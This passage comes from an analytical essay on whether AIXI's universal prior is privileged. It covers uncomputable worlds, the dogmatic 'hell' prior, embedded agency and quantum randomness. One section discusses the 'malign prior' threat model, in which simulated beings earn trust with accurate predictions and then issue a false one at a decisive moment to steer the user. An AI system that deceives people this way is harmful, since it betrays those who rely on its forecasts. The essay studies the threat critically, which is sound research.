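For example, the apparent noise in a universe might follow a list whose nth digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it runs forever. No ordinary program can print this list, since that would solve the halting problem. A machine that can revise its output can start with all zeros, run every program in parallel, and change a digit to 1 when its program halts. Every digit ends up correct, though in general nobody can tell when a 0 is final. The same kind of machine can produce the digits of Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a program written by coin tosses halts, by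 adding up the probabilities of the programs that have halted so far.

In both examples, the revisions only increase the output, read as a binary fraction. For machines restricted in this way, Schmidhuber proves that one measure in the corresponding class dominates all the others, as well as Solomonoff's prior. A machine can compute both priors in the limit, so Schmidhuber argues that anyone willing to use a prior of that kind should prefer the one from the larger class. This weakens one of the attractions of Levin's class, that it contains its own mixture, because the larger class does too.

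The larger class has a practical drawback. If such a process produced the noise in our universe, we might have no way to discover it, because some of these patterns can't be told apart from randomness in any finite time.

### A box that solves the halting problem

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has raised a related problem. Suppose someone finds a box that reports whether any given program halts, and every answer that anyone can check is right. A person might come to believe that the box is always right, but an agent with AIXI's prior cannot. The prior gives that hypothesis zero weight because no environment in its class contains a box that is always right.

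This does little harm to the agent's predictions of the box's answers. Suppose the box goes through all programs in a fixed order and outputs whether each one halts. Anyone who knew how many of the first 2^20 programs halt could find out which ones do by running them all in parallel until that many have stopped, since the rest never will. The count takes about 20 bits to write down, so a program containing the count and a short routine can print all 2^20 answers. By dominance, the agent's total log loss on those answers is at most about 20 bits plus a constant, and each doubling of the list raises this bound by roughly one bit. The agent can therefore predict almost all the answers well without believing that the box is infallible.

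A box that printed the digits of Ω would be much worse for the agent. No program much shorter than n bits can print the first n digits, so the agent would lose about one bit per digit, as if it were guessing. An agent using Schmidhuber's wider measure would lose only a fixed number of bits in total.

Hutter responds to worries about uncomputable worlds as he does to the coin with an uncomputable chance of heads. He replies that, whatever produces the data, the universal mixture loses at most a constant number of bits more than any computable predictor. A person watching Dai's box is presumably a computable predictor too, so their confidence in the box can give them only a limited advantage in predicting it.

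The reply answers the worry that people, or other computable reasoners, would predict better than the universal prior. But it does not justify leaving uncomputable environments out of an ideal reasoner's prior. Every computable predictor fails on the digits of Ω, so the universal prior can match the best of them and still fail there.

Dai doubts that any extension would be wide enough. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, he considers hypotheses written in a richer logical language. Alfred Tarski proved that such a language cannot define truth for its own statements, so it cannot describe a device that decides which of them are true. If an alien claimed to own such a device, the agent would give the claim zero probability, whereas a person would give it a small positive one.

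His other argument adapts Berry's paradox. For any prior P over the integers, "the smallest integer to which P gives less than some extremely small probability" is a short description of an integer, so a prior that favoured everything with a short description would have given that integer a higher probability. This holds for every P, so no prior can be universal in this sense. A commenter objected that the description is useless for computing the integer, so Solomonoff's method rightly ignores it. Dai answered that if physics were uncomputable, someone might build a device that finds the integer and shows it to us. The argument doesn't work against someone who counts only programs as descriptions, but it does show that no prior can favour everything that has a short description we can understand.

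### The learning coefficient

Statisticians have another notion of simplicity for models with adjustable parameters, the learning coefficient λ. It measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal settings shrinks as the required fit gets closer. In an ordinary model with d parameters and a single best setting, λ is d/2. It is lower when many settings are equally good. For example, suppose a model's predictions depend only on the product ab of two parameters, and the best value of the product is 0. Then every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is optimal, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

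The coefficient matters because, as Sumio Watanabe proved, a Bayesian mixture over all the settings has a log loss about λ log₂ n bits higher than that of the best single setting after n independent observations, apart from smaller terms. After a million observations, the log loss is therefore about 60 bits higher for a model with λ = 5 than for an equally well-fitting one with λ = 2.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect this extra loss to program length. They construct a single program that uses coin tosses to choose a parameter setting with ever greater precision and generates data from it as it goes. The program assigns any data a probability within a factor of about five of the Bayesian mixture's. The universal prior dominates this program, so the prior's log loss is at most that of the best setting plus λ log₂ n and a constant. The constant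 comes from describing the model and doesn't grow with the data.

Program length and λ can therefore rank models differently. Suppose two models fit equally well, but one takes 30 more bits to describe and has a λ lower by 3. That model overtakes the other after about a thousand observations.

The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that the two notions are equivalent. A model that allows any chance of heads for a coin has λ = 1/2, and its extra loss reaches about 10 bits after a million tosses and keeps growing. If the chance is exactly one quarter, the universal mixture also contains a short program for that chance, so the mixture's expected extra loss stays within a fixed limit. Hutter had already drawn this contrast between the universal prior and continuous ones.

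The learning coefficient also depends on the choice of model and on which of its settings fit the data best. It can't be used to weight environments before a model is chosen, so it isn't a direct competitor to AIXI's weights. It measures a kind of simplicity that program length alone doesn't capture, but the universal prior already partly reflects it.

### From many measures to no best measure

These examples invite a general argument against any ultimate prior based on simplicity:

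1. Different measures of complexity rank environments differently.
2. Several of them can supply a workable prior.
3. No neutral standard shows that one of them is better than the others.
4. Therefore no measure, and no prior built on one, is privileged.

The two programs in the table show that the measures disagree. Several measures supply priors that are usable in theory, but whether a prior is adequate depends on which worlds the agent must predict. The Levin-cost prior has guarantees for worlds that a fast program can predict, Solomonoff's prior has them for all computable worlds, and Schmidhuber's limit-computable measure has them for some uncomputable worlds as well.

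Neither point shows that the measures have an equal claim. People have invented many methods of long division, for example, and some are better than others. Without the premise about a neutral standard, the argument shows only that an advocate of one measure must defend choosing it.

Hutter denies that premise. He calls Solomonoff's choice of class and prior "essentially unique", arguing that it dominates the alternatives. Schmidhuber asks in *The New AI* which definition of simplicity is the "correct" one. He also thinks there are reasons for an answer, but his reasons favour a measure based on speed. Support for the premise is more tentative. Dai asks whether our failure to define complexity without a free parameter means that complexity is subjective, but doesn't say that it does. A commenter on his post goes further and says that every language has some bias: Turing machines favour discrete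 worlds, and English favours explanations involving minds. Müller's argument that nobody can eliminate the choice of machine supports a narrower version of the premise, about machines instead of measures.

Dominance is the best candidate for a neutral standard, because agents with different priors could all see why it matters. Suppose an agent with the Speed Prior has unlimited computing power. If it switched to Solomonoff's prior, it would lose at most a small constant number of bits on any data, because a short program specifies the Speed Prior. On some sequences it would save an unlimited number of bits. This is a good reason to switch that doesn't assume simple worlds are likely.

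But by the same reasoning, the agent should then leave Solomonoff's prior for Schmidhuber's wider measure. Schmidhuber's paper includes a proof by Hutter that no measure computable in the limit dominates all the others, so within that class the agent would always have reason to switch again. An agent that has to finish its calculations would rank the priors differently, because it could compute a speed prior but neither of the other two.

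This doesn't prove that a neutral standard is impossible, so the argument that no measure is privileged remains incomplete. But calling AIXI's prior ultimate requires a standard that selects it. Hutter relies on dominance, which ranks AIXI's prior above the Speed Prior but below a prior that AIXI does not use.

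## Does the case for the prior survive when the agent must act?

The prediction guarantees assume that the predictor sees the outcome whatever it predicted, as a weather forecaster does, so every observation tests every hypothesis that makes a prediction about it. An agent choosing between two doors, however, sees only what is behind the one it opens.

Part of the guarantee carries over to an agent that acts. Hutter proved in 2005 that AIXI's estimate of the future reward from its own behaviour converges to the true value. But its estimates for actions it never takes may stay wrong forever. If the prior makes a good action look terrible, the agent avoids it and never gets the data that would correct the mistake.

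In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Laurent Orseau (2010) proved that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal, and extended the result to agents that look infinitely far ahead and to any prior fixed in advance. In some computable environments, AIXI never comes to act as well as an agent that knows the environment.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by Jan Leike and Hutter himself, shows how much worse AIXI can behave with a badly chosen reference machine. The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity has no counterpart for AIXI's behaviour.

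### A machine that scrambles actions

Their first example is an agent that lives for m cycles and has two possible actions, 0 and 1. They take an ordinary universal machine U and build another, U′, that treats the first m bits of its input as a key. If the tenth bit of the key is 1, U′ flips the agent's tenth action before passing it to the rest of the program, which runs as it would on U.

The key comes from fair coin tosses, so whatever the agent does, every sequence of scrambled actions is equally likely. Seeing the results doesn't help, because each bit of the key affects only one action. The agent therefore expects the same reward from every policy (a rule that fixes an action for every possible history). Since all policies are equally good, even an agent that always acts foolishly satisfies AIXI's definition. Leike and Hutter call the prior that produces this result the indifference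 prior.

The example is easy to dismiss because U′ has no program of m bits or fewer, and someone has to build it for a particular lifetime. If the agent lives longer than m cycles, its later actions matter.

### The dogmatic prior

The second example is harder to dismiss. Choose any policy that a program can compute, such as "always do nothing", and call it the dogma. Now define an environment that gives percepts with exactly the probabilities of the ordinary universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows the dogma. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. With ν for the hell environment and ε for a small positive number, the new mixture is

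ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

Every environment has positive weight in ξ and therefore also in ξ′. This makes ξ′ universal, and some universal machine produces it.

With ε = 0.01, the two parts have weights of 0.5 and 0.005, so the hell environment has about 99% of the total weight. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has learned that following the dogma earns an average reward of 0.02 per cycle.

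| | Hell environment (99%) | Ordinary mixture (1%) | Expected average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the dogma | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Deviate | 0 | At most 1 | At most 0.0099 |

The agent follows the dogma even if deviating would in fact bring the maximum reward forever. It might deviate only when it expects less than about 0.01 reward from following the dogma, because it then has almost nothing to lose.

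Experience doesn't weaken the agent's belief in hell. While the agent obeys, the hell environment and the ordinary mixture give every percept the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. After a million cycles the hell environment still has 99% of the weight. Only deviating could test the belief, and the agent doesn't deviate because it believes in hell.

The machine that does this can be close to an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate that it needs at most −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, to run programs written for U, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. A 7-bit difference between machines adds at most 7 bits to a predictor's total log loss over an infinite future, but it can make an agent that acts lose almost all the reward it could have had.

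One of their examples is a prediction task in which an agent guesses each bit of a sequence and gets a reward of 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. Suppose the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. Its average reward is 1/3, which is far above 0.01, so the agent never abandons it, even though guessing by coin toss would average 1/2. The agent's beliefs about what it will see may still be very accurate. It can correctly expect two thirds of its guesses to be wrong and still make them, because it believes that a better guess would lead to hell.

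The same construction can keep an agent pulling one arm of a slot machine, or repeating any loop of actions that gives a small reward. It works against Bayesian agents in general, if we can freely change the weights their priors assign to environments.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Legg and Hutter's measure of machine intelligence looks like an independent reason to admire AIXI. It scores a policy by the reward it can expect in each environment, averaged with the universal prior's weights:

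Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

Here V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure, because it then chooses its actions to maximise this average.

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original measure, which is the score of an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible. AIXI can also score badly if its prior stays the same and the measure changes. For example, a measure could give a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI would then score at most 0.001, while any policy that starts with a different action would score at least 0.999. For every computable policy, including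 "do nothing", and any chosen margin, there is a universal machine under which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum.

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result seemed not to depend on the prior's weights, but it doesn't favor AIXI over other policies, because Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal.

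No policy B improves on a different policy A in this sense. The two must choose different actions after some history. We can define an environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes A's action and 0 forever to any other, so A does better there than B. The environment is computable even if A isn't, because its program needs to store only a finite history and one action. Even if a policy always makes the worst possible choice in ordinary worlds, no other policy improves on it in this sense, because some peculiar worlds reward it.

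Leike and Hutter conclude that all remaining optimality results for AIXI are trivial or subjective, and that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine. This seriously weakens the performance argument for the prior. A predictor with any universal prior has a guarantee against every environment in the class, even if the constant is large, but an acting agent has no such guarantee because some universal priors make it useless.

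### Replies and what they cost

A natural objection is that nobody would choose these machines. Leike and Hutter agree that both should count as unnatural, and they consider requiring short compilers to and from an agreed machine. If people could agree on that machine, the test would exclude the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because U′ needs m extra bits to run U's programs. But it wouldn't reliably exclude the dogmatic prior. One compiler is 7 bits long for ε = 0.01. The length of the other depends on the complexity of U, the dogma and ε, and "always do nothing" takes very few bits to specify.

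A prior based on an ordinary programming language would presumably give a hell for disobedience about as much weight as a heaven for disobedience, and the two would roughly cancel. That makes the dogmatic prior look contrived, but this relies on a judgement about which environments deserve similar weights, which doesn't follow from the machine's universality. Even with a natural machine, Orseau's result would still apply to the agent, because it covers every prior fixed in advance.

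Leike and Hutter explain that a threat of hell does not deter AIXI if it looks only one cycle ahead, because it then cares only about immediate reward. Hutter's earlier results show that such an agent does succeed at sequence prediction. But it would ignore all later rewards.

Others avoid the problem because their environments let them recover from mistakes. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. If the process is also ergodic, then, roughly speaking, no action makes any state permanently unreachable. When an agent mixes only over processes of this kind and its effective horizon grows without limit, its expected reward converges to the best possible. This is a strong result, but AIXI's advocates wanted an agent for all computable environments, including those where a mistake can kill the agent, break equipment or do other irreversible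 damage.

A more general remedy is to make the agent explore. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, describe knowledge-seeking agents, which seek information instead of reward and eventually learn their whole environment. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, from 2013, adds this kind of exploration to AIXI. Lattimore showed that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal. This means that the gap between the reward it can expect and the most any policy could expect from the same position, averaged over time, shrinks to zero in every environment in AIXI's class, whichever universal machine supplies the prior. No agent can meet the stronger standard, which requires the gap itself to shrink to zero in every one of these environments.

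Because BayesExp is compared only with the best policy "from the same position", it can meet the standard even after an irreversible mistake. Suppose it explores a pit that it can never climb out of, where nothing it does brings any reward. The best policy from the bottom of the pit also gets 0, so BayesExp is performing perfectly by this standard. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* adds that BayesExp has to explore so much that it takes actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

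How cautiously an agent should explore depends on its prior. An agent that finds an unfamiliar berry should probably leave it alone if it thinks the chance of poison is one half, and might well try it if it thinks the chance is one in a billion. Before the agent has any relevant evidence, those probabilities come from its prior. Exploration can help an agent overcome a bad prior in worlds where mistakes are reversible, but where they aren't, the agent needs a good prior before it starts.

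### An agent that is not part of its world

All of these results assume AIXI's division between agent and environment, in which nothing in the environment can alter the agent's policy. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating the player. A real agent is made of the same stuff as its surroundings, so its computations follow the same laws as everything else, and it can damage its own hardware.

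AIXI's hypotheses are all lower semicomputable environments, but its own choices are harder to compute than that. A world containing a working AIXI is therefore generally missing from its hypotheses. Such a world gets no prior weight, so the usual convergence theorems don't apply to it.

The most direct repair is to apply the universal prior to the whole history, so that programs must predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI and show that it can fail even in a very simple environment, one that returns each action as the next percept. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the action. AIXI's ordinary mixture avoids this problem because it takes actions as given and predicts only the percepts.

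This failure is less damaging than it sounds, because it requires an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen to defeat the mixture, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. Rescaling the probabilities of the next symbol to add up to 1 also lets the mixture learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether something similar works for random environments is an open problem.

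Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what machines will probably output, even when those machines can consult the device. It randomises some answers to avoid contradictions. An agent with access to it need not be harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so a world containing the agent can have positive weight.

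*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a November 2025 paper co-authored by Hutter, develops this into a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. The prior is now over universes that each include the agent, rather than over environments, and simpler universes still get more weight.

The change affects how such agents behave in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that thinks of itself as outside the world will betray even an exact copy of itself. One that predicts its own actions can treat its decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The simplicity weights favor this reasoning because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, since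 much of the program for one agent can be reused for the other.

So the repaired prior still favors simplicity, but that preference now also influences what an agent believes about itself and how far it expects others to resemble it. The repaired prior isn't AIXI's, since it assigns weights to different things. If an ideal agent must treat itself as part of the world, AIXI's prior as Hutter defined it can't be the ultimate one, though a similar prior might be.

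### Reasoners inside the hypotheses

The universal prior includes programs that simulate whole universes. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that some of those universes may contain intelligent beings who might try to influence whoever is using the prior. People who accept this argument call the prior "malign".

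*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case in which people want to know what someone would write after thinking for a year in a sealed room. They give a universal predictor a stream of sensor data, ask it to predict the writing, and act on the answer.

One way for a program to predict the data is to simulate our universe and pick out the sensor. The laws of physics may be short, but a long further description may be needed to find one sensor on one planet. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), the fullest statement of the argument, considers a rival that goes roughly as follows:

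1. A short program simulates some other simple universe for an immense time and reads its output from a place there that is easy to specify. The universal prior doesn't charge for running time.
2. Intelligent beings evolve in that universe. They discover that its physics is simple, and infer that programs simulating it have a noticeable weight in other people's universal priors.
3. They work out which places such programs are likely to read, and where in other universes people use the prior to make important decisions.
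4. They write accurate predictions of one of those data streams in those places. The programs that read them gain weight with every correct prediction.
5. At a decisive moment, they write something false that will lead the user to do what they want.

The beings need to predict only some of the possible data streams. Xu guesses that they could target only one in a million to one in a billion universes, those whose version of the prior favours the beings' own universe, and only one in a thousand of the decisions made there. This would save about 30 to 40 bits compared with a program that had to cover every case. Xu also guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a suitable universe. That estimate starts from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and allows eight bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life. Nobody knows how large such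 a pattern would have to be, so the figures show only that the argument isn't obviously hopeless.

Xu argues that a program needs no extra code to predict correctly and then lie, because the beings it simulates decide to lie, and that decision follows from the physics of their universe. This is a reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that only predicts correctly.

The prediction guarantee doesn't rule the argument out either. Suppose the rival programs together have 2^40 times the weight of the program that simulates our universe correctly. While they all predict correctly, the rivals determine almost the whole forecast. By dominance, a universal predictor can lose at most about 40 bits more than the correct program in total, so the rivals will lose their influence after a limited number of badly wrong predictions. That limit is reassuring if only predictive accuracy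 matters, but if someone acts on the forecast, a single false prediction at the right moment may be enough to cause harm.

Another objection is that nothing inside a universe reveals how an outside program reads its output. A critic raised this in the comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, after Christiano restated the argument there. In the critic's example, a machine has 80 output rules with three options each, so there are 3^80 possibilities, and neither intelligence nor effort helps the beings guess the right one. Christiano answers that they don't have to guess, because they can write the same message in many places at once, including the universe's most energetic events and star-sized clumps of matter, and ignore the places they can't control. A rule that happens to read an ordinary camera is also very peculiar, so the honest program needs extra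 bits to specify an obscure output rule too. This seems a good answer to the claim that the beings can't succeed, but it leaves open which kind of rule takes fewer bits to specify.

The blogger nostalgebraist objected in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) that the beings would have to understand the universal prior well enough to control it, with much less computing power than using the prior requires. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. The gap would have to be extreme for the exact prior, which is uncomputable, because the beings are themselves part of a program.

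Some people deny that this counts as manipulation, arguing that if the prior is right to give weight to the possibility that we are in someone's simulation, we should take that possibility seriously too. Cole Wyeth, who co-wrote the work on joint AIXI, used to agree. His *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) gives a reason for doubt based on AIXI's separation from its world. The universal prior does not assume that its data come from a place where someone is making predictions, rather than from the inside of a star. A hypothesis that places the data in the ordinary world therefore needs extra bits to locate an inhabited planet and a robot's sensors. A hypothesis about beings who care only about decision-makers needs few of those extra bits, because that interest already narrows down the location. On this view, the prior would favour the simulation partly because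 of a mistake about the agent's own situation.

Wyeth still doubts the scenario as a whole, because it requires the other universe to be simple, produce life fairly early, and have a lot of spare computing power, and its inhabitants to care about influencing other universes. He also argues that the moments at which they would intervene must have short descriptions, and that such moments become rarer over time. A predictor that keeps seeing its ordinary physics continue should eventually learn that nobody will interfere, though this may take many years. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

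One could also limit programs' running time so that they cannot simulate civilisations. A commenter on Wyeth's post uses such a time-limited predictor and reports that versions of the main guarantees still hold. Another replies that a time limit would usually exclude our universe, because simulating it takes so much computation. The best remaining program might then be some other efficient predictor with a prior of its own, and perhaps with goals.

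The problem may not be specific to AIXI's prior. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and can be replaced by a more general one. If so, switching to another prior would not necessarily help. But the lack of a clearly better rival is not enough to justify AIXI's prior. The simulated beings and the dogmatic prior are both problems because two hypotheses can agree on everything an agent has seen and disagree about the one action or moment that matters most. The agent's choice then depends on its prior, and it may not get a second chance if it chooses badly.

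## Does the simplicity of physical law support the prior?

Physicists can write their most fundamental laws on about a page, and those laws cover almost everything anyone has measured. Chen (2022), in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, calls physical laws "strikingly simple" and adds that there was no a priori reason they had to be. Perhaps their simplicity supports AIXI's prior, which the arguments so far could not single out.

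The argument compares how likely compact laws are under two hypotheses. If worlds come about in a way that favours short programs, we should expect compact laws. Suppose instead that every set of laws up to a million bits long is equally likely. Almost all of these sets are close to a million bits long, and the chance that the laws fit into 160,000 bits is about 1 in 2^840,000. By Bayes' rule, finding compact laws would shift the odds overwhelmingly towards the first hypothesis, almost regardless of the prior odds.

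Chen, a philosopher of physics, does not use simplicity this way, because complicated laws can fit the same data. In James Clerk Maxwell's theory, a few equations govern charged particles and the electromagnetic field. Chen constructs a rival theory with only particles and an enormously complicated law that lists the value the field would have had at every place and time. The particles move as they do in Maxwell's theory, so every experiment has the same result. We reject the rival because it is complicated. Our belief that the laws are simple therefore comes partly from the preference for simplicity it was meant to support. Chen accepts that preference as a basic principle, which *Laws of Physics* (2023) describes as "not justified by anything else".

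Part of the argument still holds. Whatever the true laws are, a short theory fits a vast number of measurements, and it would fit them even if we had no preference for short theories. The evidence is better stated as the fact that our records of the world are highly compressible.

### How long is the program for known physics?

In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) roughly estimated the length of a description of gravity and the standard model of particle physics, which covers all other known phenomena. The equations take about one line, and the twenty or more measured constants bring this to about a page. Defining the symbols takes a second page, and building up numbers and sets from basic logic takes a third. A C program that simulates the universe would be longer, perhaps ten pages or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). Hutter guesses that the shortest program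 on a universal Turing machine might be only a tenth as long. String theory is more elegant, but its description is about as long because it must also specify which of the theory's many solutions describes our universe.

Hutter calls these numbers a "quick rule-of-thumb guess" and admits that the combined axioms are probably inconsistent as they stand. The constants, at least, take few bits to specify. Ten decimal digits take about 33 bits, so twenty constants at that precision need fewer than 700.

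The estimate leaves out much of what a program would need to reproduce what an observer sees: the initial state of the universe, the results of all random events, and the observer's location and powers of perception. Location also takes few bits. If about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, 75 bits pick out the Sun, another 3 pick out Earth, and 33 more pick out one person among seven billion. Hutter gives no separate figure for the initial state. Random events could be by far the largest item, since every fair coin toss adds a bit.

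The total description length has to include the bits needed to locate the observer, however few they are. A very short program can write out all the binary numbers in order as one endless string, which contains a complete record of our universe. If only the program's length counted, this program would rank as simpler than every theory in physics. But to find our record in the string we would need an index about as long as the record itself, so the program's shortness is no evidence that our world is simple or complex.

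### Do we find only the laws we can write down?

Gregory Chaitin argues in *The Halting Probability Omega* that a law has to be much simpler than the data it explains, "otherwise it explains nothing". On that definition, every law anyone finds will be compact. Scientists call whatever the laws leave unexplained initial conditions, noise or history, so it is unsurprising that the laws themselves are short.

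Selection explains why our laws are short, but not why they cover so much. Among all possible records of a given length, fewer than one in 2^1000 has a program more than 1,000 bits shorter than the record. People could not compress a typical record that much, however hard they looked. Selection also doesn't explain why the laws keep fitting new measurements.

Our existence could also create a selection effect, since living things presumably need regular surroundings and couldn't be around to study a world without patterns. But life on Earth doesn't obviously need the same equations to hold in distant galaxies, or to hold to ten decimal places, so selection effects weaken the evidence that simple physical laws provide for the prior without removing it.

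Another objection is that people developed much of calculus to describe motion, so it is no surprise that the laws of motion are short when written in calculus. Hutter's estimate partly answers this because it includes the pages needed to define the mathematics. The choice of language could explain all the compactness only if basic logic, or the instruction table of a small universal machine, contained thousands of bits of physics, and both are too small for that.

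According to Plus' *Is the Universe simple or complex?*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that what we find simple depends on our background knowledge, which depends in turn on the laws of physics, and that even what counts as a proof depends on those laws. In a world with different laws, other operations might be elementary. Its inhabitants might base their reference machine on those operations and find their own laws short. If every inhabited world looks simple to its inhabitants, compact laws are weak evidence that some process favours worlds that are simple on our machines.

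Even if we set these objections aside, compact laws support simplicity priors in general rather than AIXI's in particular. If two priors each give at least an even chance to laws as compact as ours, observing such laws cannot shift the odds between them by more than a factor of two. Priors whose weights fall somewhat faster or slower with program length could meet this condition, and so could the Speed Prior, which also penalises running time. The observation is strong evidence against a prior that reverses the ranking of every environment with a program shorter than a billion bits, because such a prior makes compact laws extremely improbable. The prediction theorems could not exclude that prior, so the observation adds to the case they make.

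If we compared the remaining priors by the weight they give to the exact laws, rather than to compact laws in general, a prior whose reference machine has the known laws built in would easily score highest. But only someone who already knew the physics could have picked that machine.

### A million quantum coin tosses

The outcomes of quantum measurements appear to be random, and some people have thought that this refutes the universal prior. The Born rule gives the probabilities of these outcomes, and under it some measurements work like fair coin tosses. The forum post *Born rule or universal prior?* pointed out that a record of a million such tosses should have a complexity of about a million bits, and claimed that the universal prior implies a substantially lower number.

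Another post, *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior*, gives a fuller version of this argument. After a million random-looking tosses, every program that fits them is already long enough to encode them, so adding "and then a thousand heads" makes it hardly any longer. An agent with the universal prior should therefore expect the tosses to start following a simple pattern, but real quantum coins show no such tendency.

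A fair coin is a simple hypothesis, because a short program can specify the environment that gives every toss a probability of one half. Suppose that program is 20 bits long. By dominance, the universal prior's total log loss is then at most 20 bits more than that of someone who knew the coin was fair, however many tosses there are.

Compare a fair coin with a coin that is fair for a million tosses and then always lands heads. Both fit the record equally well, but the second needs a longer program because it has to specify when the change happens. If this takes 30 more bits, the odds against it are about a billion to one. The Born rule gives a thousand heads in a row a chance of only 1 in 2^1000, so the posts were right that the universal prior makes this outcome much more probable. But the agent still expects an ordinary mixture of heads and tails next, and the first tail after the millionth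 toss rules out the switching coin.

*Born rule or universal prior?* conceded the point and traced the error to imagining the prior as a mixture of programs that each print one fixed infinite sequence. Wei Dai had also argued that anyone who abandons the universal prior for the fair coin after seeing random data must have given both some weight at the start, and that a mixture of the two is itself a universal prior.

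Quantum randomness neither refutes AIXI's prior nor gives it much support. An agent using the prior would predict quantum outcomes nearly as well as anyone could if they were random, and would learn the pattern if a program generated them.

### Is quantum randomness only pseudorandom?

The Speed Prior is riskier, because it implies that a short, fast program produces the apparent randomness. According to Schmidhuber, this program determines when each neutron decays and how each measurement of entangled particles turns out. The decays of widely separated neutrons might then follow a common pattern. In 2000, he suggested that the main reason for the lack of evidence might be that nobody had systematically looked for it.

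If a 100-bit program correctly predicted the next 1,000 tosses of a quantum coin, that single success would be decisive. Any given prediction has a 1 in 2^1000 chance of matching a fair coin's tosses, and there are only 2^100 programs of that length, so the chance that any of them would match by luck is at most 1 in 2^900.

A record that no program could compress would be strong evidence on the other side. The Speed Prior assigns such a record at most roughly the square of its probability under a fair coin, or about 2^(−2000) instead of 2^(−1000) for 1,000 tosses. But *Experiment indicates that Realism, not Locality, is false in Quantum Mechanics* (2025) states that "only not-randomness can be demonstrated". A failed search for a short program rules out only the programs that were tried. Schmidhuber gives the example of the second billion binary digits of π, which look random although a short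 program computes them. Gaps in the data make the search harder, since someone who saw only 7, 19, 54 and 57 would be unlikely to guess that they came from a list of the numbers from 1 to 100.

Several groups have since compared quantum bits with pseudorandom ones. *How Random Is Quantum Randomness?* (Calude, Dinneen and Dumitrescu, 2009) tested strings of about four billion bits from quantum devices, mathematical software and the digits of π, and found some statistically significant differences. *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (Abbott, Calude and colleagues, 2018) found no strong advantage for the quantum strings, and some of its results were ambiguous. *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability* (Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer, 2021) tested two more quantum generators with almost a thousand times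 the statistical power. Its tests use the bits in a randomised check of whether large numbers are prime, which should work especially well if the bits are incompressible.

In *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?* (2023), Agüero Trejo, Calude and colleagues claim the first experimental demonstration that the output of a quantum generator is incomputable. They used a superconducting circuit with three energy levels, and they call the results robust and statistically significant. But they also explain that no statistical test can decide whether a sequence is computable, because an experiment produces only finitely many digits, and changing finitely many digits of a sequence doesn't affect whether it is computable.

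Their proof of incomputability relies on physical assumptions. One is that if repeated measurements give a computable sequence, the quantity measured had a definite value beforehand. Another is that this value does not depend on what else is measured at the same time. Someone who believes in a hidden generator can reject either. *Indistinguishability between quantum randomness and pseudo-randomness under efficiently calculable randomness measures* (2023) is less favourable, since its title reports that such measures do not distinguish the two. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026), a review, calls the complexity criterion unsuitable for finite sequences and appeals to Bell's theorem instead.

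Bell's theorem concerns two distant experimenters, usually called Alice and Bob, who each choose a measurement to make on one of two entangled particles. Some of the correlations between their results are too strong for each particle to be carrying its own instructions. If a program determines the results, it must therefore sometimes use one person's choice to determine the other's result. Suppose Bob's result depends on Alice's choice. Bob cannot read her choice from his result unless he knows the program, but Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, show how he could learn it:

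1. Alice and Bob agree on an upper limit for how long the program runs. They also agree on a computable schedule that no program within the limit can predict.
2. In some rounds of the schedule, both make prearranged choices. Bob searches a list of all programs within the limit for the first one that fits his results so far.
3. In the other rounds, Alice's choice encodes part of a message. Bob uses his current program to pick a measurement whose result should reveal what she chose.

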